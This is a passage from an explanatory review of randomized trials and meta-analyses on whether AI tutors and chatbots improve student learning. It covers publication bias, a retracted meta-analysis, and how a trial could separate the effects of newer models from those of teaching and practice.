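Students with free access scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text (95% range roughly 0.11 to 0.56). Students with delayed access scored 0.13 SD higher (roughly -0.11 to 0.37), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Students with free access to the tutor read for almost six minutes before their first question and asked more as they went on, while the delayed group sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor appeared. Fischer and colleagues had predicted that delayed access would work better, because students with free access might skip the reading. They now think that students learn better when they can clear up confusion immediately. Their explanation is plausible, but if the delay made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large between the two AI groups about 7% of the time.

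Students' own beliefs were less accurate. Those with only the text thought someone should read for about 17 of the 25 minutes before turning to a tutor. Confidence in test results also rose as much in the delayed group as in the group with free access, although the delayed group's scores improved less.

The comparison group had little to do. These students spent 25 minutes on a few pages and couldn't take notes, highlight the text or leave early. The tutor may therefore be better than rereading but no better than ordinary study methods. In the English schools, pupils who took notes learned more than pupils who used a chatbot.

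Fischer and colleagues also conclude that the tutor mainly helped students who knew less at the start and those who procrastinated less. They base this on a significant gain in one half of the sample and no significant gain in the other for each trait, but neither difference between the halves was statistically significant when they compared them directly. The clearest difference was between students who badly wanted to avoid boredom, who gained nothing, and those who didn't mind it, who gained about 0.5 SD.

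### Better scores and the same knowledge in Munich

Bassner, Lenk-Ostendorf and colleagues in Munich compared Iris, a teaching tool, with both ChatGPT and no AI. Iris, which the Munich group had presented in *Iris* (2024), gives programming students hints and counter-questions instead of complete solutions. *Knowledge Markers* (2026), a paper on the design of programming courses, cites the trial, whose title gives the result as *Less stress, better scores, same learning*.

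Both AI tools helped students with the programming exercise, but neither raised their knowledge. This is some evidence against the idea that students will learn more as long as a tool withholds the answer. A good enough hint can get a student past the difficult part of a problem almost as well as a solution can. However, unlike plain GPT-4 in Turkey, ChatGPT did not reduce learning in this study, so there was no loss for Iris to prevent.

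### Lower grades at Maryland

The University of Maryland built its own study assistant and tested it in autumn 2025. The tool ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials each instructor selected. Instructors could choose between a tutoring mode and a direct instruction mode, so the tool didn't necessarily withhold information.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, to teach with or without the tool. They compared instructors of the same or similar courses. The grade loss of 0.37 SD mentioned earlier applies to sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. The loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

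Within the same courses, students with access also viewed fewer pages on the course website (-0.37 SD) and were active there on fewer days (-0.51 SD). The 0.90 SD fall in participation covers discussion posts, assignments and quizzes.

Liu and colleagues worry that the tutor replaced other studying. Some of this would be harmless, such as asking the tutor for a deadline instead of looking it up. But students who used the tutor were more likely than non-users to say they asked their instructors fewer questions about the course. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11% were about practice or test preparation, and under 1% were for comments on the student's own work.

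This explanation is doubtful because few students used the tool. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that just 15% of the students in the study did. If the tutor had affected only its users, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD to lower the average by 0.37 SD, and their participation would have had to fall by 6 SD. Even if the 15% includes students without access, so that perhaps 30% of those with access used it, the losses would have to be about 1.2 and 3 SD, which are still too large to be believable.

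In an October 2026 commentary titled *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Brendan Bartanen welcomed the trial as important but questioned its headline result. The low use of the tool is a good reason to doubt that result. Instructors who had the tool may have taught differently, for example by setting fewer online activities, which would have affected everyone in their classes. The result could also be due to chance. With 30 instructors, a few strict graders or a few who rarely use the course website could make the two groups look quite different, however many students they teach.

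The trial also measured final grades, not results on an unassisted test. Its results are still a reason not to assume that an optional tutor can do no harm. The trial showed no sign of a benefit, and Palmer reports that the university is holding off on a wider release.

### The econometrics assistant in Chile

Gallegos's econometrics assistant, GPT-UAI, was also optional. Gallegos built it inside ChatGPT from ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions. Both trials gave every student access to it and varied only the emails students received, so neither can show whether a course-specific assistant is better than ChatGPT or than no AI at all. In the second trial, about 95% of the comparison group used at least one general AI tool for studying.

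As described earlier, only the emails with advice on how to use the assistant measurably raised exam scores. Gallegos also found some evidence that this advice changed how students worked. The share reporting strongly tutor-like use rose by about 10 percentage points.

Students who got the advice also rated the course readings and laboratory sessions as slightly less useful. If they spent less time on those and still did better on the exam, displacing other study isn't harmful when the replacement teaches more.

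### Letting instructors design the tool

The broadest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), gave instructors much more control. It recruited the instructors of 55 classes in subjects such as statistics, data analysis and forecasting. The instructors designed their own uses of AI, with technical help from the researchers. Just allowing ChatGPT on homework did not qualify. Most classes combined several uses, such as a tutor for exam practice, a coach that asked questions, or a simulated company whose staff students could interview.

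The researchers randomly chose which classes would introduce their tools immediately and which would wait at least a term. They compared changes in exam scores with results from the same instructor's earlier classes. Average scores rose by 0.26 SD relative to the classes that waited, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.51. All exams were supervised and in person. Course activity did not detectably change (-0.05 SD), unlike at Maryland.

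Students everywhere could already use ordinary chatbots, so this is reasonable evidence that a well-planned teaching tool can add something beyond what they offer. The evidence is weaker because the instructors had volunteered and knew which of their classes had AI. They also knew what would be on the exam, so their tools may have prepared students for it unusually well. Students most often said they valued practice and exam preparation.

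The researchers also excluded ten class-terms (a class in one term) because students could have used AI during the exams. That was sensible, but they had not planned it before the trial. They excluded another two in which instructors didn't properly introduce their tools. One of these instructors found the AI's answers too inaccurate and ran out of time to improve them. Excluding such failures could make the method look better than it would be in practice, but analyses that included them gave similar results.

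### What explains the differences?

The table compares the main trials. Effects are in standard deviations, and they are not equally reliable.

| Trial | When students used the tool | What the comparison group had | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In lessons led by a teacher | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 |
| Nigeria | After school, with a teacher | No AI sessions | +0.24 |
| Berlin, free access | In a 25-minute study session | The same text | +0.34 |
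| Berlin, delayed access | In the last 15 minutes | The same text | +0.13, not significant |
| Munich | During a programming exercise | No AI | No detectable gain |
| Maryland | Whenever they chose | The same course without the tool | -0.37, in grades |
| Chile, advice | Whenever they chose | The same assistant without advice | +0.22 |
| 19 universities | As the instructor designed | Courses that had not yet introduced their tools | +0.26 |

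Only the Turkish and Munich trials compared a teaching chatbot, an ordinary chatbot and no AI. In Turkey the hints prevented a loss in learning but produced no gain, and in Munich they made no difference. Withholding answers therefore seems to protect learning where students would otherwise copy, but neither trial shows that it teaches students more than they would learn without AI.

Teachers were closely involved in most of the successful trials, and Google and Fab AI call their involvement essential. Fischer and colleagues cite Nigeria as a case where AI helped only in combination with teacher guidance. The Nigerian trial can't show that the guidance was necessary, because no group used Copilot without a teacher. The Berlin students did well without a teacher, though supervisors made sure they stayed for the full session.

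A teacher or a timetable may matter mainly because it gets students to use the tool. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the primary-school children who had scheduled time for an AI reading platform never used it when left to work independently. The rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a human tutor to keep children engaged raised use by one to four minutes a week, but reading did not improve. Children used the platform so little that the trials show almost nothing about whether it could teach them to read.

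Results also depend on what the comparison group was doing. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so ordinary lessons there may be easier to improve on than a well-taught university course. Good practice software is much harder to improve on. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used the online learning platform Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo coached students instead of giving answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what Khan Academy practice achieves without the AI tutor. Students made little real use of Khanmigo, so the software's exercises could account for the whole gain.

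A tool can also take time away from the practice it is meant to support. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* compared mathematics software with and without AI help among more than 6,000 middle-school students. Students with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately. Whether they benefited overall depends on how much they learned from the help. At Maryland, the apparent loss of practice was far larger, but the tutor probably wasn't the cause because too few students used it.

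The results seem to depend more on the combination of timetabled use, a task that students must do themselves and a weak alternative than on any feature of the chatbot. This is a judgment across very different trials, none of which kept the tool the same while varying whether a teacher was present. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) gives another example of how much the setting may matter. A researcher on the Maryland trial also studied an AI tutor for middle-school mathematics, where a small amount of practice seemed to help struggling students.

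### Who ran the trials?

Google, which makes Gemini, ran the Sierra Leone trial. It also ran the UK classroom trial with Eedi, whose platform the 165 students used. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* reports that students succeeded on 66% of later, harder topics after help from Google's LearnLM, compared with 61% after help from human tutors and 56% after fixed written hints. Human tutors checked LearnLM's messages before students saw them and approved about three-quarters with little or no editing.

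Google had an interest in a good result from its Sierra Leone trial. It reduced the risk of bias by publishing its analysis plan beforehand and paying an outside firm to do the testing, but it still chose the setting, the training and how to present the findings. Independent researchers have not yet repeated the trial.

The Berlin researchers thank a co-founder of the company behind their tutor for collaborating, but report public research funding. The World Bank, not Microsoft, did the evaluation in Nigeria. Universities or their staff built the Munich, Maryland and Chilean tools and presumably also wanted them to work, so their null and negative results are more credible, at least as evidence that they weren't hiding failures.

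Other failures may have gone unpublished. The economist David Deming counted 49 broadly positive results among 75 studies of AI in education, with 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), he argues that publication bias is probably not serious, because 9 of the 14 studies that had clearly registered their plans in advance were positive, almost the same share as among all 75. Fourteen studies are too few to show this. If they are typical of registered studies, the true share of positive results could be anywhere from about 35% to 87%. Counting positive results also gives a 25-minute laboratory session the same weight as a trial across 19 universities.

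## Have the learning gains grown since 2023?

Far more studies report learning gains from AI now than in 2023, but this doesn't show that students learn more from chatbots than they did then. The tools may have improved, but researchers may also have started running different kinds of trials, or journals may have preferred trials with favourable results. Some of the best-known research summaries are too unreliable to settle the question.

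### A retracted estimate

In May 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a meta-analysis by Wang and Fan that combined the results of 51 ChatGPT studies. The estimated effect on learning performance was 0.87 standard deviations (SD), enough to move an average student to about the 81st percentile. That is three times the 0.29 SD that structured human tutoring achieves.

Six days later, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers posted a reanalysis of the same data. They found substantial publication bias and concluded there was no evidence of an effect on learning performance. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, note that the reanalysis got only a fraction of the attention. The editors retracted Wang and Fan's paper on April 22, 2026, after two Norwegian scholars complained. The retraction note mentions "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined confidence in its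 conclusions.

In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) read the studies underlying Wang and Fan's meta-analysis and found some obvious problems. Most of the studies also appear in an earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues. Among the 20 articles that only Wang and Fan used, one duplicated another, one had been retracted, one had no comparison between students with and without ChatGPT, and one was itself a meta-analysis.

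### How publication bias inflates an average

Suppose a chatbot raises scores by 0.1 SD, and many research teams test it with 50 students in each group. Their results will vary by chance, and about 7% of the teams will find a statistically significant gain. If journals publish only those results, the average published gain will be about 0.48 SD, nearly five times the true effect. Adding more studies of this kind would narrow the confidence interval around the average but wouldn't correct the overestimate.

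Researchers can partly correct for this, for example by checking whether small studies report larger gains than big ones. In the broadest attempt, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues analysed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. They found severe publication bias, and correcting for it cut the average effect by about two-thirds, to 0.196 SD (95% range 0.000 to 0.323).

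The individual results varied so much that even the corrected average is of little use to a school. Bartoš and colleagues expect the effect in another study to fall anywhere between a loss of 1.5 SD and a gain of 1.9 SD. They looked for circumstances in which AI consistently helped and didn't find any.

They also found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023. ChatGPT appeared only a month before 2023 began, so nearly all the earlier studies must have tested other kinds of AI. The comparison therefore suggests that average results did not jump when chatbots arrived, but it is little help in judging whether chatbots have improved.

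### What did the studies compare?

*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana. All 39 meta-analyses of AI in education report substantial benefits. O'Neill examined 14 of them, which other papers had cited more than 3,000 times, and found serious flaws in every one. Some of the underlying studies had impossible statistics or invented references, and some cited papers about generative AI that were supposedly published before the technology was public.

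Many of the studies couldn't have measured what AI adds to learning. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week studying with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another measured whether students felt less anxious after chatting with a bot. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits, which probably discouraged researchers from submitting disappointing results.

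Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, objects to any average across all uses of AI in education. She compares it to asking whether mathematics education works, which depends on how teachers teach it. O'Neill is now doing a meta-analysis with sounder methods, and Barshay reports that the results are far less favourable.

Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh warns that technology companies may become the main trusted source of evidence on AI in education if academic research stays this weak. He wrote this in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a post republished by the National Education Policy Center in the United States.

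Lawson and colleagues systematically checked the comparisons in two of the meta-analyses. They asked whether students with and without ChatGPT were taught with similar methods, had equal practice for the final test and studied for the same amount of time.

| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons examined | 63 | 46 |
| Groups matched on all three | 6 | 3 |
| Groups clearly differed on at least one | 20 | 17 |
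| Too little information to tell | 37 | 26 |
| ChatGPT group could use it on the final test | 7 | 8 |

The problem in the last row is the most serious, because those tests measured how well students performed with help, not how much they had learned. The differences in teaching methods also mostly favoured ChatGPT. In 18 of the 19 comparisons from Deng and colleagues where the methods clearly differed, the ChatGPT group had help, such as feedback, that the other group did not get.

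Of the 27 comparisons from Deng and colleagues in which the ChatGPT group did better on a proper test of learning, only one definitely had matched groups, so we can't confidently attribute the other gains to ChatGPT. However, a poorly described comparison isn't necessarily unfair, and most of the studies that found no difference were also too vague to judge. The check therefore doesn't prove that bad comparisons produced the good results.

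### A smaller pool of better trials

Contractor and Reyes were much more selective, including only randomized trials with at least 50 students, a comparison group without AI and an unassisted test. Fourteen trials qualified, and the average gain was 0.19 SD (95% range 0.08 to 0.29). This is almost the same as the corrected estimate by Bartoš and colleagues, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the two pools contain very different studies.

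The average is also less certain than its range suggests. The four trials with more than 500 students (in Turkey, Nigeria, Nottingham and Sierra Leone) have a simple average gain of about 0.09 SD, while the ten smaller trials average about 0.28 SD. Publication bias would produce this pattern, but so could differences between the trials, since results from the four large ones alone range from a loss to a gain of about a quarter of an SD.

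The size of the gains also depends on how results are converted into standard deviations (SD). Contractor and Reyes count the two German programming experiments as gains of 0.25 and 0.42 SD, but the simple differences between the groups' improvements are about 0.09 and 0.20 SD.

Newer tools don't clearly do better in these studies. Dental students in Wuhan who trained for a week with videos and GPT-3.5 gained 0.67 SD over those who had only the videos, one of the largest gains. Google's Guided Learning, tested in Sierra Leone in late 2025, produced a gain of 0.26 SD. The subjects and tests differed too much for this comparison to show that the older model taught better.

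### Do newer tools do better in mathematics?

Strohmaier and colleagues at the University of Education Freiburg run a living meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning. They update it every two months and estimate results separately for each year's tools. In the sixth version, from November 2026, they estimate an average gain of 0.52 SD (95% range 0.32 to 0.72) across 37 studies with 6,061 participants.

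The estimated gain was 0.42 SD for tools from 2022, 0.52 for those from 2023 and 0.74 for those from 2025. It did not rise steadily, since it was lower for 2024 tools than for 2023 ones. The ranges for 2022 (0.08 to 0.78) and 2025 (0.40 to 1.06) also overlap a lot, partly because they are based on only six and eight studies, respectively.

The researchers tested whether the year of the tool matters by calculating a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data. The explanation in which the year matters predicted the data about 1.7 times as well as the one in which it doesn't, which is weak evidence. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now put the chance that the year matters at about 62%.

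How teachers and students used AI mattered more clearly:

- **Role of the teacher:** The gain was 0.68 SD where AI supplemented a teacher's lessons, but only 0.09 SD where it replaced the teacher.
- **Hours of use:** The gain was about 0.39 SD for one hour and rose by 0.14 SD with each doubling of the time.

Either pattern could make newer tools look better. If trials of 2025 tools gave students about five times as many hours as trials of 2022 tools, that would account for the whole 0.32 SD difference. Strohmaier and colleagues analysed each characteristic separately, so they can't rule this out.

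The overall average probably overstates the gain as well. Seventeen of the 37 studies did not assign students or classes at random. In the twelve that randomly assigned individual students, the average gain was 0.35 SD. The researchers found no good evidence of publication bias, but after allowing for it they could not exclude an effect of zero (range 0.00 to 0.72). They cite a meta-analysis of science, technology, engineering and mathematics by Boolzen and colleagues, which found a gain of only 0.076 SD after correcting for publication bias.

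The living format at least lets the researchers fix mistakes. They dropped one study because they had misclassified its comparison group, and another because it used a different team's data without acknowledgement. After they removed these two studies and added five new ones, the average gain fell from 0.57 to 0.52 SD. It had risen overall since the first version in January 2026, but the average can change without any change in the tools.

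### Smaller losses in the Chinese county

Many of these problems don't arise in the Chinese school records, because Strömberg and colleagues could track AI's effect over time in one place with the same kinds of exam. For each month, they estimated the loss among students who had started using AI five months earlier. This estimated loss fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025.

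All these students had used AI for the same length of time, so individual practice can't explain the change. But the students who started in 2025 may have differed from those who started in 2022, so the researchers also followed a fixed group who said they had started in October 2022. That group's loss shrank by roughly the same amount, though its members' experience with AI also grew over that time, to more than two and a half years.

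The two results are more convincing together than separately. By June 2025, students with five months of experience were losing about as much as those with years of it. This suggests that the main cause was something that changed for both groups, such as the tools, the teaching or the advice students gave one another.

The early figures are shaky, however, because few students used AI in 2022 and 2023. Those in the fixed group also reported starting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they had either misremembered the date or used some other tool. If many started later, their first estimates reflect less than five months of use.

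The losses became smaller but did not turn into gains, and the total harm grew because AI use spread so quickly. The estimated reduction in the county's average exam score was 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024 and reached 9.9% in June 2025.

### More studies, and different ones

Deming became more optimistic in 2026. In January he had found only a few good studies, which showed clearly that AI without guidelines or restrictions harmed learning. By November he had read 75, about two-thirds of them broadly positive, and he concluded that AI can improve learning.

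The new studies are a good reason to change one's mind about what AI can do, but they don't show that AI has improved. Deming based his two views on different sets of studies, and many of the trials he read in 2026 tested models from 2023 or 2024. He also suggests that publication bias may now favour negative results, because they have received most of the media attention. But media attention affects which studies the public hears about, which is different from whether researchers publish them.

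Stanford's reviews of school-related research have grown just as quickly. The March 2026 review by Fesler and colleagues included 20 papers. In November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues added 32 more, published between October 2025 and June 2026. They chose the 32 from 868 new papers, of which 201 were randomized trials or similar studies.

| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with strong causal evidence | 20 | 52 |
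| Learning once students lose access to AI | Mixed results | Better when AI supports study than when it does the work, but neither consistently helps |
| General-purpose chatbots | Less promising than tools with teaching safeguards | Educational tools don't always do better |
| Students' experience | Positive, sometimes at the cost of deeper thinking | Positive, often without more learning |
| Long-term learning gains | Not shown | Still not shown |

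The main change is in the results for general-purpose chatbots. The first review included the Turkish trial, where students did worse after using plain GPT-4. The update includes two studies in which American college students learned unfamiliar material with ordinary chatbots and did better on unassisted tests. One of them, the Middlebury trial, used GPT-4o. The newer model may not explain the better result, because the students were also older, had a different task, and had no practice exercises to copy.

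The mix of settings and subjects also changed. Most of the new papers come from universities, and the number with outcomes in science and technology rose from 3 to 16. Only five of the new studies of student tools took place in American schools. Some gains lasted three days to a week, but none of the studies shows whether they last longer.

The average effect can rise simply because later studies look at a different mix of uses. Suppose a chatbot always raises scores by 0.3 SD when students use it to understand a new topic and lowers them by 0.2 SD when they use it for practice exercises. If three of ten early studies are about new topics and seven are about exercises, the average is a loss of 0.05 SD. If the proportions later reverse, the average becomes a gain of 0.15 SD.

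### What could have improved learning?

The county's smaller losses probably don't come mainly from more accurate chatbot answers. Students who rely on a chatbot's explanations now get fewer wrong ones, but Chinese models could already answer around 90% of ordinary school questions early in the period that Strömberg and colleagues studied. That left limited room for improvement on everyday homework.

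Companies have also designed tools specifically for teaching. Hints prevented the loss in the Turkish trial. But in the living meta-analysis, tools that developers or researchers had modified to improve their mathematics or teaching did no better than unmodified ones (0.51 and 0.54 SD). Most of the unmodified tools were probably used in carefully planned lessons, and the planning may have had the same effect as modifying the tools.

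Students may have become better at using chatbots. Walker and colleagues cite a study by Anand and Idan in which students who were better at prompting the AI and at filtering and checking its output learned the most from it. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that steered students to use the same tool differently, for example by giving them guidance or requiring them to take notes. Test scores rose in four.

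But practice with AI doesn't always improve study habits. In the Chinese county, it seems to have made students more efficient at outsourcing their work. Strohmaier and colleagues point out that none of their 37 studies measured students' experience or skill with AI, so nobody yet knows how much these matter.

Better teaching may be the best-supported explanation, since gains in the living meta-analysis were much larger when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons. Teachers can also reduce the harm by giving less weight to work that AI can do. Deming describes a course at Brown University that banned AI but could not enforce the ban on a take-home exam, where the average score was 96%. The professor then announced a supervised final exam. Many students dropped the course, and the average score on the final was 49%. The final may have been harder, but students who know they will face a supervised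 exam have more reason to study.

Strömberg and colleagues also suggest that losses in China were smaller because students or teachers adapted. This is plausible but not established, since they have no records of how lessons or homework changed.

### Why better answers can mean less learning

A more accurate chatbot is a better tutor, but it is also better at doing students' homework for them. Suppose a student could earn 75% on an assignment with an hour's work. Copying from a chatbot that is right half the time would take ten minutes and earn 50%, so a student who cares about marks has a reason to do the work. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, copying earns a better mark and saves 50 minutes. The student would then work through the assignment alone only if they valued learning for its own sake or worried about the exam.

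The effect on a whole class depends on how many students change their behaviour. For example, if 60% of students use an early chatbot for explanations and gain 0.2 SD, while 40% have it do their work and lose 0.2 SD, the class gains 0.04 SD on average. If a better model raises the gain from explanations to 0.3 SD but also leads more students to have it do their work, so that only 40% still use it for explanations, the average gain falls to zero.

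These numbers are invented, and different ones could easily give the opposite result. If the share of students who outsource stayed at 40%, the better model would raise the average gain to 0.10 SD. Better AI could therefore help students in supervised lessons while harming those who do graded homework alone.

A student who copies a wrong solution from a chatbot gets a poor mark and may decide to do the next problem without help. If the chatbot's answers are accurate, the student gets no such warning and may not notice the lack of practice until the exam.

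### How to test whether newer models teach better

To isolate the effect of the model, researchers would have to test old and new models at the same time. They could randomly assign students to a 2023 model, a current model or no AI. Both chatbots would have the same chat window and instructions, and students wouldn't know which model they had. Everyone would get the same lessons, exercises and study time, then take an unassisted test immediately and another a few months later.

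Half of the students in each group should earn marks for correct practice answers, and the other half should earn marks only on the tests. This would show whether a more accurate model helps students who want to learn but harms those who have a reason to copy. Researchers would also have to record what students asked, because the groups could get equal test scores if the benefit of better explanations were offset by students having the model do more of their work.

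Repeating the trial with new students every year would separate the effect of better models from the effects of more practised users and better teaching. If the old model produced no gain in the first year and a gain of 0.08 SD two years later, the improvement would have to come from the students, their teachers or other changes at school, because the model hadn't changed. If the latest model produced a gain of 0.12 SD in that later year, the extra 0.04 SD would come from the better model. Companies can withdraw or alter their chatbots, so the old model should be one that researchers can download and keep.

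To reliably detect a difference of 0.1 SD between two models, such a trial would need about 1,600 students using each, or about 800 each if earlier scores predicted half of the variation in the results. Testing whether the difference depends on how teachers award marks would take several times as many students. The whole Turkish trial had nearly a thousand students, and it could detect the harm from plain GPT-4 only because that effect was larger, at about 0.2 SD.
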